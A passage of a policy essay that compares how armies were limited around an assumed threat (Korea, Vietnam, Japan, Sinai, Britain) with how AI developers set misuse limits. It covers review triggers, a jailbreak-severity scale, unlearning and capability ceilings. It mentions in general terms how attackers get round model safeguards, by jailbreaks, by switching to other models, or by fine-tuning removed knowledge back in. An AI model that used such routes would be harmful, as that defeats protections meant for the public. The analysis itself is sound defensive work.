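Trusted access could also have prevented the problem. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders after the incident, and encourages others to apply. Providers could make such programmes more useful by offering emergency access to companies under attack, but they would have to verify applicants quickly, and an attacker might pose as a victim. Defenders who enrol in advance avoid waiting for verification during an attack, but they benefit only if the programme permits the work they turn out to need.

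GLM-5.2 is also the kind of model that worries people who want stricter limits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an evaluation that found it only a few months behind leading closed models in ability but far behind them in safety. In a July letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'. The companies acknowledged that such models carry real risks, and some of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. But a ban on releasing GLM-5.2 to the public would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the attack.

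## Military forces limited for an assumed threat

AI developers have only a few years' experience with threats that differed from the ones they expected. Governments have been building armies around an assumed enemy for much longer, and historians can compare their assumptions with the wars that followed. South Korea's army grew out of a force for fighting rioters and guerrillas but then faced an invasion, while South Vietnam's army prepared for an invasion and first faced guerrillas. Japan and Egypt accepted limits on their forces largely to reassure other countries, and both later loosened them.

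### South Korea, 1945 to 1950

American troops occupied southern Korea in September 1945, while Soviet troops held the north. Two months later a board of American officers proposed a Korean army and air force of 45,000 men, with two fighter squadrons. Washington put off the decision until after talks with the Soviet Union about a government for the whole country. Lee (1987), in *The Impact of US Forces in Korea*, writes that the United States apparently did not want to risk a misunderstanding with the Soviets.

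As a stopgap, the occupation authorities set up a constabulary, a police reserve that trained as infantry and carried captured Japanese rifles. It began recruiting in January 1946. It had to meet internal threats: riots, uprisings and later a guerrilla movement that North Korea supported.

American policy deliberately excluded invasion from the threats that southern Korean forces were meant to handle. A policy paper of April 1948 called for forces able to protect the country against "any but an overt act of aggression", as quoted in the National Security Council's *The Position of the United States with Respect to Korea* (1949). In January 1948, a committee had warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that if American troops left, the United States would have to accept eventual Soviet domination of Korea as a probability, according to Korean War Online's *The House Divided*, a chapter of the US Army's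 official history. The Joint Chiefs saw little strategic value in staying.

The profile changed in March 1949, when the National Security Council was preparing to withdraw the last American troops and wanted South Korean forces that could deter an attack from outside as well as keep order. The constabulary had become an army only three months before. Kaye, a US Army major, points out in the monograph *Set Up for Failure* (2017) that the force had trained for internal security for three years before it was renamed and given the job of defending the country.

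Its equipment did not change to match. The United States agreed to equip 65,000 soldiers, mostly as infantry. They got rifles, light mortars, small anti-tank guns and a short-range howitzer, but no tanks, medium artillery or combat aircraft.

#### Why the army had no tanks or combat aircraft

The expectation of guerrillas did much to shape South Korea's force. According to Korean War Online, General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, wanted an army only strong enough to keep order. He saw no need for an air force, since it would have no part in internal security and could not become strong enough to defeat the North's. Secretary of State Acheson (1949) reported in an April telegram that the South had received 20 light liaison planes and that the US Army was not considering any more.

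Fear that the South would attack the North also played a part, but the evidence for this is more about general aims than particular weapons. MacArthur thought the army should offer token resistance to an invasion but be organised so that nobody could plausibly call it a threat to the North. Some American officials also worried that Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, would march north if he had offensive weapons. Isegoria's *The best damn army outside the United States had no tanks*, a blog post that reproduces a popular account, makes the stronger claim that the American embassy withheld heavy weapons to prevent such an attack.

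That explanation fits poorly with the requests of Americans in Seoul, who would hardly have asked for fighter-bombers if they had mainly feared a southern offensive. In October 1949 Colonel John Baird, a senior American adviser, wrote to Ambassador John Muccio that the South urgently needed some defence against air attack, and recommended F-51 fighter-bombers. In December Brigadier General William Roberts, who led the advisory group, asked for 40 of them and for longer-range howitzers. Muccio supported the request for more aid.

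Roberts did not ask for tanks, and the better-documented reasons here are cost and terrain. South Korea's defence minister had requested 189 tanks in October, but Colonel William Wright, standing in for Roberts, advised against them because the country was rough, the roads poor and the bridges primitive. Kaye adds that tanks and heavy howitzers would not fit within the aid budget. Congress had appropriated about $1.3 billion for military aid worldwide that financial year, and South Korea's initial share was $10.2 million, less than 1%. Most of this had to be spent on ammunition and spare parts, because an army of about 100,000 was wearing out equipment meant for 65,000.

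The official record therefore supports more than one explanation. Internal disorder shaped the original force, and the wish not to provoke the Soviets or the North helped keep it small. By the time anyone asked for tanks, officials cited money and bad roads. They may have believed those reasons and also found them convenient. An official who feared that Rhee would use tanks meant for defense to invade the North did not need to write that down if the budget already ruled out tanks.

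#### The two sides in June 1950

Most figures in the table come from Korean War Online's *Armed Forces of North and South Korea*, a chapter from another volume of the official history.

| | North Korea | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 117,000, plus 18,600 border troops | About 98,000, of whom 65,000 were combat troops |
| Tanks | 150 | None, but 27 armoured cars |
| Main artillery in an equipped division | 48 guns and howitzers | 15 howitzers |
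| Maximum range of that artillery | 11 to 13 km | 7.5 km |
| Aircraft | About 180, including 110 fighters and attack planes | 12 liaison planes and 10 trainers |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. ARSOF History, a US Army special operations publication, notes that estimates of the northern army run as high as 223,000. One volume of the official history describes all 180 northern aircraft as combat planes, while the other counts about 60 of them as trainers. Only five of the South's eight divisions had a howitzer battalion, so the average southern division was weaker than it appears in the table.

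The North had about 1.4 soldiers for each southern one in the units that would do most of the fighting, but its advantage in equipment was much greater. Its artillery could shell southern positions from beyond the range of return fire, and had already done so in border clashes. Most southern units were still training at battalion level, while about a third of the northern army had served with the Chinese Communist forces.

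Fifteen months earlier, in March 1949, the National Security Council had put the North Korean People's Army at about 56,000 men, fewer than the 65,000 in the southern army. But the same paper mentioned reports that Korean units in Manchuria were at least as large as all the North's army and security forces combined. Many of those soldiers later joined the North Korean army, which the Soviet Union was supplying with tanks and aircraft. The Americans had noticed how the threat could grow, but they had equipped the South according to the size of the threat at the time.

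#### The invasion and the argument about it

By June 1950 the South had virtually wiped out the guerrillas. The army had dealt with the threat behind its original design.

North Korea invaded on 25 June and sent its tanks along the roads that the advisers had thought unsuitable for them. According to Kaye, the South had no weapon that could penetrate the armour of the North's Soviet T-34 tanks. Within a week the North held everything north of the Han River, including Seoul, and almost half of the South's soldiers were dead, captured or missing. American and other United Nations forces intervened, and the defenders eventually held a perimeter around the port of Pusan.

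In March 1950, the United States had promised nearly $11 million in military aid. When the invasion came, only a few hundred dollars' worth of signal wire had arrived, and $350,000 worth of equipment was in transit.

Accounts differ on whether the Americans saw the attack coming. Kaye writes that the Koreans, the advisers and American intelligence all expected an invasion and were unsure only of the date. The official history states that government agencies failed to forecast it adequately (Korean War Online reproduces the passage). Both can be partly right, because expecting a war at some point is different from warning that one is about to start. Officials also disagreed about whether the South could withstand an invasion. In early June Muccio told a Senate committee that the North's tanks, aircraft and heavy weapons would give it the margin of victory in a full-scale invasion. A week later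 William Foster, who helped run the economic aid programme, told another committee that the southern army was ready for any challenge from the North.

The optimists had an incentive to rate the southern army highly, since a strong one made it easier for the United States to leave. Such an incentive can distort a threat profile even if nobody lies. In April 1949 Rhee announced that American troops would soon withdraw and that the southern army could repel any attack. Butterworth (1949), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, credited Muccio with persuading Rhee to take the initiative and called it "a real triumph". Two months later an American general justified the withdrawal to Congress by testifying that the South was better equipped than the North.

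Historians have often blamed the American advisers for the collapse. *The Best Little Army* (Gibby, 2013) argues that the advisers knew the army's weaknesses and were trying to correct them when the war started, by shifting its training from fighting guerrillas to conventional defence. It also credits them with building the organisation that allowed the army to survive its defeats and grow into a strong force later in the war. This is a fair defence of the advisers, but the decisions made in Washington remain open to criticism.

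Nobody can show that tanks would have saved South Korea. In October 1947 General John Hodge, who commanded the occupation, believed that a southern force able to hold off the North could be ready within a year if it had equipment and instructors. But MacArthur told the Joint Chiefs in January 1949 that the United States could not build a southern force capable of stopping a full-scale invasion. Tanks would also have needed trained crews, fuel and mechanics, and a third of the army's vehicles did not work. The missing weapons probably made the defeat faster and worse, but the army would still have been inexperienced with them.

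The South's weakness may even have affected the decision to attack it. A speaker interviewed by American RadioWorks says that Stalin worried in the spring of 1949 that the South would attack once the Americans had left, and grew bolder when it did not. If so, the South's army reassured its neighbour by being visibly unable to invade, and that reassurance made an invasion of the South look safer.

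### South Vietnam from 1955

American officers took over the training of South Vietnam's army from the French in 1955, less than two years after the fighting in Korea stopped. They assumed the main danger was another invasion across a border, this time from North Vietnam. Lieutenant General Samuel Williams, who led the American advisers from late 1955 to 1960, had commanded a division in Korea. He saw guerrillas mainly as a diversion that might draw the army away from the border before the real attack.

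The way this army was organised and trained left it without an ability it would need. By 1959 the advisers had helped reorganise it into seven standard infantry divisions of about 10,500 men each, replacing a mix that included smaller light divisions. The new divisions trained to move and fight as large units. Protecting villages was mostly the job of two local forces, the Civil Guard and the Self-Defense Corps, which had old weapons and little training. A team from Michigan State University wanted the Civil Guard to be a rural police force, while Williams wanted its members to be more like soldiers who could support the army.

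These forces were limited more by their organisation and training than by their equipment. An AI developer would be limited in a similar way if it assigned its main safety staff to preventing biological weapons and left fraud to a small team with poor tools. It would be ill prepared for fraud even though it had forbidden nothing.

The insurgency grew first. In January 1959 North Vietnam's leaders approved armed struggle in the South, where communist fighters were already killing local officials. A year later, guerrillas overran an army regiment's headquarters near Tay Ninh, north-west of Saigon, and took hundreds of weapons. President Ngo Dinh Diem then ordered the army to form ranger companies to fight guerrillas, and by early 1961 Washington had a counterinsurgency plan. Neither quickly changed the army, which had spent five years preparing for a different threat.

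But the invasion also came. In 1972 North Vietnam attacked with tanks and heavy artillery, and the South held with the help of massive American air power. In 1975 the North attacked again, with no American aircraft to oppose it, and took Saigon on 30 April.

This sequence is why historians still argue about the original choice. Andrew Krepinevich, in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), blames the US Army for preparing itself and its ally for the kind of war it preferred to fight and neglecting the population's security. Harry Summers, in *On Strategy* (1982), argues that North Vietnam's regular army decided the war and that concentrating on guerrillas distracted the United States from that enemy. Other accounts put more weight on Diem's choice of commanders for their loyalty, since a badly led army would have struggled in either kind of war.

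Krepinevich's case is stronger for the years up to 1960, when the army needed to protect villages and mostly could not, while Summers's is stronger for 1975, when village militias could not have stopped armoured columns. The advisers had identified a real threat but misjudged which threat would come first, so their correct prediction about 1975 was little help to village officials in 1959.

The case also shows the danger of basing the assumed threat on the last disaster. The United States had just suffered severe consequences from preparing South Korea's army mainly for internal security, so it corrected that mistake in the next country. A company that has just dealt with one damaging kind of AI misuse could easily do the same and design its next limits around an attack that later attackers have little reason to repeat.

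### Japan's Self-Defense Forces

Two assumed threats shaped Japan's armed forces. The first was an attack on Japan, which during the Cold War mainly meant an attack by the Soviet Union. The second was that a rearmed Japan might again attack other countries, as many Japanese people and many of Japan's neighbours feared after 1945. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war and the threat or use of force to settle international disputes.

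Japan founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Under what the government calls an exclusively defence-oriented policy, they may use force only after an attack, and then only as much as defence requires. Their equipment must stay within the minimum needed for self-defence. Successive governments have said this limit excludes intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers.

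The rule is close to a need-based limit because it starts from the task of defending Japan. But that task does not always determine what should be allowed. For example, a fighter plane has to fly far enough to meet an approaching bomber, and a plane with that range may also be able to bomb another country.

When Japan chose the American F-4 Phantom as its new fighter in 1968, opposition politicians objected that the plane could threaten neighbouring countries. The government had the Japanese version, the F-4EJ, built without the American model's bombing computer and gave up in-flight refuelling, which would have extended the plane's range. The F-4EJ could still intercept other aircraft. These changes removed only the abilities that worried people, and were understandable to both the Diet, Japan's parliament, and foreign governments.

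Japan gradually restored capabilities that the government had chosen to leave out. In the 1980s it began to upgrade many of the planes with a new radar, better bombing equipment and the ability to fire anti-ship missiles. Planners now assumed a threat from Soviet ships as well as bombers. By then Japan was also buying the F-15, a newer fighter, and had decided to keep that plane's refuelling equipment. It received its first tanker aircraft in 2008.

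The limits on the F-4EJ signalled Japan's intentions more than they restricted its long-term capabilities. Japan owned the planes and had engineers who could modify them, so the limits lasted only as long as the government wanted them. Someone who downloads an AI model is in a similar position if fine-tuning can restore the knowledge that a developer filtered out. But Japan had to hold a public debate, find the money and rebuild the planes one at a time, which gave its neighbours years of notice.

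In October 1976 Japan's government adopted a defence plan that called for a basic, balanced force, which could watch over the country in peacetime and deal with a "limited and small-scale" invasion without outside help. Japan would rely on the United States against anything larger. The plan did not size the force to a specific threat. The force was meant to keep Japan from becoming a power vacuum that might tempt others, without trying to match the growing Soviet forces nearby. A week later the cabinet decided to keep defence spending within 1% of gross national product, a general ceiling that stayed in place until 1987.

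The plan still assumed some things about the threat, including that relations between the great powers would stay fairly stable and that the American alliance would hold. It also described a kind of attack, a "small-scale" invasion, without naming an attacker. It differed from an ordinary threat profile mainly in that a new Soviet division in the Far East did not automatically require a response from Japan. Its defenders thought this would prevent an expensive arms race. Its critics replied that a force planned without regard to what the enemy can do might be the wrong size when it is needed.

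Japan was not invaded, so neither view was tested. The threat shifted towards missiles, first from North Korea, which fired one over Japan in 1998, and increasingly from China. In December 2022 the government decided to acquire what it calls counterstrike capabilities, meaning weapons that can hit military targets in another country after an attack on Japan has begun. It planned to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly about 1,600 km, and extend the range of a Japanese missile. The government argued that missile defences alone could no longer deal with the threat.

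Whether this decision ended the old policy is disputed. The government says it did not, noting that it told the Diet in 1956 that striking an enemy's missile bases could count as self-defence if there were no other way to stop an attack. For more than six decades it had held that such strikes could be lawful but had chosen not to acquire weapons for them. Critics reply that the policy was credible because of that choice, and that missiles able to stop further attacks could also be used to start a war.

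Historians also disagree about how much the limits contributed to Japan's long peace. The limits may have calmed Japan's neighbours, but the United States also kept troops in Japan and promised to defend it. Japan's limits were safer than South Korea's because American forces supplied what Japan gave up, including long-range striking power. South Korea had no American promise of defence in June 1950, and American troops had left the year before.

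### Egypt's forces in Sinai

In 1956, 1967 and 1973, Egypt and Israel fought over the Sinai peninsula, which lies between the Suez Canal and Israel. When they made peace in March 1979, Israel agreed to return the Sinai and Egypt agreed to limit its forces there. The assumed threat was another surprise attack by a regular army. Keeping tanks far from the border would give Israel time to notice an advance and call up its reserves.

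A security annex to the treaty divides the area into zones and sets the limits by distance from the border:

- In the west, next to the canal, Egypt may keep one mechanised infantry division with up to 22,000 personnel and 230 tanks.
- In the middle, it may have four battalions of border troops, up to 4,000 people in all, with light weapons and wheeled vehicles.
- In the east, along the Israeli border, the treaty admits only Egyptian civil police with light weapons and international observers.

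Israel also agreed to keep no more than 4,000 troops and no tanks in a narrow strip on its side of the border. Since 1982 an independent organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers, has checked that both sides comply.

The limits were aimed at armies, and neither country has invaded the other since. The later danger came from militants, who were not bound by the treaty and were strongest in the east, where Egypt could keep only police. In August 2012 gunmen killed 16 Egyptian border guards near Rafah, on the edge of Gaza. An insurgency spread after the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, and the main militant group joined Islamic State the following year. In 2017 attackers killed more than 300 people at a mosque in northern Sinai.

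Egypt and Israel could adapt because the treaty lets them change the security arrangements by agreement. They had already done so in 2005, when Israel was withdrawing from Gaza and agreed to let Egypt post 750 border guards along its border with Gaza. As the insurgency grew, Israel agreed to much larger deployments, including tanks and attack helicopters in areas where the treaty bans them. In 2018 The New York Times reported that Israel had also carried out more than 100 air strikes on militants in Sinai with Egypt's approval. In 2021 the two armies agreed to increase the permanent Egyptian force around Rafah. Militant attacks fell sharply in the following years.

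The exceptions let Egypt use heavy weapons against militants while keeping the general limit, and gave Israel a say over each increase. This works only while the two governments trust each other enough to agree quickly. Israeli officials complained in 2012 and 2025 that Egypt had brought in more forces than they had approved. Soldiers who come to fight militants may stay after the fighting, and tanks sent against insurgents could also be used in the kind of attack the treaty was written to prevent.

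Analysts disagree about how much the limits helped the insurgency grow. Some argue that keeping the army out of eastern Sinai left a gap that smugglers and militants filled. Others blame Egyptian governments for neglecting the local Bedouin, excluding many of them from jobs and making mass arrests. The violence got worse after thousands of soldiers arrived, which supports the second view. The limits probably slowed Egypt's first response, but lifting them did not quickly end the insurgency, which had local causes.

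### What carries over to AI

In March 1949 the United States revised its description of the threat to South Korea but left the South Korean army's equipment largely unchanged. An AI developer could do the same by adding expert teams or states to the threats in its published thresholds while keeping classifiers built to detect a novice's questions. A new threat description has no effect until someone changes the limit, and budgets, staff and habits can all delay that.

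Each limited force also depended on someone else to deal with threats outside its scope. Japan could rely on the United States, while South Korea got help only after the invasion had begun. AI developers have nobody to rely on in this way, but a developer that publishes the gaps in its threat profile at least lets governments and other companies see what is left for them to do.

The limits on South Korea did not restrain North Korea, which had a different supplier. Similarly, an attacker can avoid the limits on one company's model by using another's. Such limits can also hold back defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. A possible partial remedy, based on the example of Sinai, is to agree in advance on who may grant exceptions and how, so that the general limit can stay in place.

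But developers can correct some limits on AI systems much faster than governments can re-equip military forces. Months after the United States had promised South Korea new aid, almost none had arrived, and Japan took years to refit its fighters. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and returned the model to the public in less than three weeks. A developer that can correct a limit this fast can start with a rougher guess about the threat, provided that it watches for signs that the guess is wrong. This applies to classifiers and access rules, but a limit made by filtering a model's training data is harder to correct, like a plane built without some of its parts.

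Some mistakes are much worse with AI models than with tanks because models can be copied. If the United States had given South Korea 189 tanks, Rhee would have had only those 189, and each would have needed fuel, ammunition and a crew. Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. A government can also stop sending spare parts to an army that misuses its weapons, but a developer has no similar way to restrain someone who misuses a downloaded model.

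Armies are also easier to watch. Israel can look for Egyptian tanks by satellite and ask observers to count them, and the North's build-up left signs that American officers could report even if Washington discounted them. The people who might misuse a model are scattered among millions of ordinary users, and many of them look just like researchers or students. A developer therefore has less warning that it has assumed the wrong attacker, and may learn of the mistake only after someone has misused the model.

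Military limits and AI restrictions also have different purposes. Egypt and Japan accepted limits on their own forces so that other countries would feel safer. Such a limit has to be visible, and it works best when the other side can check it. A restriction on an AI model, such as a classifier that blocks questions about viruses, is more like a locked medicine cabinet. It is meant to stop some of the people who use the model, and publishing exactly what it blocks could help them get round it. An agreement between rival governments to cap the abilities of their AI systems would be more like the Sinai limits, since each side would want proof that the other was complying.

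These four cases also cannot show how often a limit based on an assumed threat goes wrong. They are well known partly because the threat changed. Armies that prepared for the right enemy, or deterred it, are studied less. The same bias affects the evidence about AI safeguards, because a failed safeguard makes the news, while a would-be attacker who gives up after a refusal usually leaves no public record.

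## Updating the threat profile, and limits that do not need one

AI developers get little warning that they have assumed the wrong attacker, so they need a routine for checking. A developer can review its threat profile on fixed dates, reopen it after certain events, or give it an expiry date after which someone has to justify it again. It can also try to set limits without a threat profile, although the main ways of doing so all still rely on some assumption about threats.

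### Scheduled reviews and triggers

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer kept to a fixed review schedule, but waiting for the next review can delay updates. If a threat changes at a random moment, the outdated profile stays in force for six months on average with yearly reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended that the US government reassess how AI affects the country's most vulnerable critical functions at least once every one to two years.

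A year between reviews now looks long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open-weight models, are six to seven months behind American ones. An American developer that assumes attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere could be wrong before its first yearly review.

Triggers can be faster. Useful ones might include:

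- The developer bans users who don't match the profile, like the working scientists Anthropic found.
- A model that anyone can download becomes able to do the restricted task.
- A step outside the model gets cheaper or easier, such as making DNA.
- The share of legitimate requests that the restriction blocks rises above a stated level.

The last of these would prompt corrections in the other direction, such as Anthropic's August revision of its biology limits. But a trigger works only if someone notices the event, and misuse is harder to notice when people use a downloaded model.

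Few developers had committed to watching for such changes by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring risk factors outside the model, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of drawing dangerous behaviour out of a model. Google DeepMind got 50%, partly because it considers its own progress in using AI to speed up research. Meta got 25% for acknowledging that lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse.

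A few companies had firmer schedules for testing their models. Anthropic got full marks for setting test intervals by both time and computation, and the Korean company Naver came close by promising to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. These schedules determine when staff test the model again, but they don't require anyone to check whether the attackers have changed.

Most companies also lacked a way to add a danger they had not foreseen. Meta scored highest here, with 75%, because its framework allowed for new areas of risk. However, its process started only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that made one difficult step much easier might not have triggered the process.

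The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Several of the companies have rewritten their policies since. But the study had already found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. A review rule should therefore require the developer to publish what it changed and why, except for details that would help an attacker.

### A baseline that moves

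Even if the attackers stay the same, the help they can get elsewhere keeps changing. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published after Fable 5 returned to the public in July. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores.

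| Axis | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? |
| Breadth | On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the method into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find or obtain the method? |

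If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example when a weakness will take a long time to fix.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let an AI model find the flaw that month would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. The same behaviour from a jailbroken model today would have a severity of zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

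Developers have a reason to remove limits that no longer hinder anyone. OpenAI's *ai policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available. If so, many limits that rest on uplift will lose their justification, and someone has to keep track of when that happens to each one.

A zero means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger. The flaw itself can still do harm, as Log4Shell can to a clinic that never installed the update. The scale also contains an assumption about the attacker. It gives the highest mark for capability gain to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences, so one that helps only novices scores lower. That may be right for computer security, but a developer that used the same scale in biology could underrate the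 danger from novices, whom most biological thresholds cover.

A moving baseline works better for assessing a single jailbreak than for setting a capability threshold. Suppose ten successive releases each make an attacker 5% more effective than the best tools already available. Each release looks almost harmless on its own, but together they make the attacker about 63% more effective. A developer needs a fixed baseline, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, to measure that total increase, and a moving one to decide whether fixing a particular jailbreak would help.

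### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed services to budget on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a major war for ten years. Britain and its allies had just defeated Germany, and the country was deep in debt, so the assumption was reasonable. In July 1928 Winston Churchill, then head of the Treasury, persuaded the government to restart the ten years every day. A committee was supposed to review the assumption annually, but the assumption stayed in force unless the government decided otherwise.

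The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria and attacked Chinese forces in Shanghai, where Britain had large interests. Ministers warned that the public finances still limited what they could spend. Annual defence spending had fallen from £766 million in 1919–20 to about £102 million.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the ten-year forecast was correct every day until September 1929 and wrong for its last two and a half years in force. A government that checked only whether the forecast had held so far would have found nothing wrong with it in 1932.

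Historians disagree about how much damage the rule did. John Ferris argues that it had little influence on the services' budgets in the early 1920s, and the Treasury would have pressed for cuts in any case. But arms manufacturers lost skilled workers and factories during the years of low military spending, and Britain could not replace them quickly once it decided to rearm.

The daily renewal wrongly put the burden of proof on the armed services, which had to show that a war was coming. The Treasury, which saved money for as long as the assumption lasted, did not have to justify it. An AI developer that leaves states out of its threat profile is in the Treasury's position, because it saves the cost of stronger security for as long as the profile stays unchanged.

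An expiry date can reverse that burden if the developer decides in advance what will happen when nobody renews the profile. If the profile leaves out states, its expiry could require stricter security until someone justifies the omission again. Choosing a default is harder for a block that mainly burdens outside researchers. If the block lapsed automatically, a missed meeting could give the public access to help with pandemic viruses. Keeping the block and making the developer announce that its justification has expired would be safer. Temporary exceptions, like those Egypt and Israel agreed for Sinai, also need an end date, or they may become permanent without anyone noticing.

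### Limits based on need

A developer that doesn't trust its forecasts of attackers can base limits on what the system needs for its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of this idea, the principle of least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks.

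Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If someone leaves a task off a list of permissions, a legitimate user gets blocked and complains, so the mistake is soon found, but if someone leaves a task off a list of prohibitions, nobody has a reason to complain, and the gap can stay open for years. Anthropic's older biology classifiers had a gap of this kind, which let the new toxins through.

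*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023) applies the idea to a language model's knowledge. Casper, an AI safety researcher, proposes that models in high-stakes settings should have only the knowledge they need for the intended application. A developer could use a whitelist of abilities to keep or a blacklist of abilities to remove. The main attraction is protection against failures that nobody has anticipated. For example, a model that can only transcribe doctors' dictation can't help with a rocket, even if its developer never considered that risk.

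Training a general model for a narrow job doesn't achieve this, because large models tend to keep what they learned earlier. Casper suggests training on strictly selected data from the start, or compressing a model so that it keeps its performance only on the target tasks. He also sets demanding tests. A model stripped of knowledge useful for bioterrorism should fail at the dangerous tasks even when someone asks in a rare language, uses a jailbreak, fine-tunes it on a little relevant data or shows it the relevant papers. It should still pass a school biology exam.

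Commenters on the post objected that a model might still piece together dangerous knowledge from ordinary textbooks. They also objected that a model that has learned nothing about harm may fail to recognise harm when someone tries to manipulate it.

A need-based limit works well when somebody can describe the job. A general assistant's job is to help with nearly anything, so a list of permitted tasks would either cover almost everything or exclude many legitimate users. Casper accepts that many systems will have broad abilities, but argues that everyone can agree they shouldn't be able to do everything. The post's example is an image generator that cannot make fake pornography of real people. That limit is sensible, but it is based on an assumed threat, that people will misuse the generator in that way.

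A developer also has to assume a threat when the permitted job is itself dangerous. A vaccine laboratory needs a model that understands how viruses spread, and least privilege gives no reason to withhold that knowledge. The developer still has to ask who might steal the model or join the laboratory under false pretences. Even when a list of permitted tasks determines what a limit should cover, the developer needs some idea of who will try to break it to decide how strong to make it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the work needed to get round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker, although they warned that this work is often hard to estimate for computer systems.

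### Planning by capabilities

Military planners have tried to prepare for an attack without naming the enemy. During the 1990s the Pentagon sized its forces mainly for two nearly simultaneous regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard opponents. In its *Quadrennial Defense Review* of 30 September 2001, it adopted what it called a capabilities-based approach, which meant planning around how an opponent might fight instead of who the opponent is or where the war will be. Staff had written most of the document before the attacks of 11 September, which came from an enemy that few force plans had included.

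A hospital can plan in the same way by keeping offline copies of its patient records, without predicting which criminal gang will lock the records and demand a ransom. The copies would help after an attack by a gang, a foreign state or a runaway AI agent, or after a flood.

The approach makes it hard to decide how much is enough. Planners who prepare for tank warfare in general, rather than for a particular army, have no enemy tank count to match, and an armed service can imagine a use for almost any weapon it wants. Japan's 1976 defence plan, which also named no attacker, drew a similar complaint. The Pentagon's review reintroduced some of what it had left out by listing regions where American forces should deter aggression and calling for enough forces to defeat attacks in two places at overlapping times. In 2018 the *National Defense Strategy* put competition with China and Russia back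 at the centre of American planning.

Ee and colleagues describe a comparable choice for AI developers. A threat-based approach collects the methods that malicious actors use, so that defenders can prepare. A functional approach lists the safety activities that every organisation should carry out whatever the threat, such as governance and protection against insiders. The functional approach gives some protection against unknown threats, but makes it hard to set priorities or check which threats it covers. For scale, the standard American catalogue of security measures for computer systems has about 1,000 entries. Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach, mainly because it was the most developed, and then adding the threat-based one.

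Planning by capabilities removes the actor from the threat profile, but someone still has to choose which forms of attack to prepare for. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, for example, would cover an unexpected hacker but not an unexpected kind of harm.

### General ceilings

A ceiling on overall ability would also cover kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Discussing recent advances in breaking cryptography, Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining abilities people had not considered, and that it is wrong to assume it will do only a fixed list of things. If that is right, capping general ability may be the only way to restrict a dangerous skill before anyone knows it exists.

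In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose such limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. Altman and Brockman think that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding.

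#### Measuring overall ability

For the yardstick, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text the model has not seen, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token that came next in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

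*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over this modest improvement, models went from fluent conversation to what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This supports setting a general ceiling rather than limits based on a list of threats, but nobody can be sure where a safe ceiling would be.

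Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

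| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

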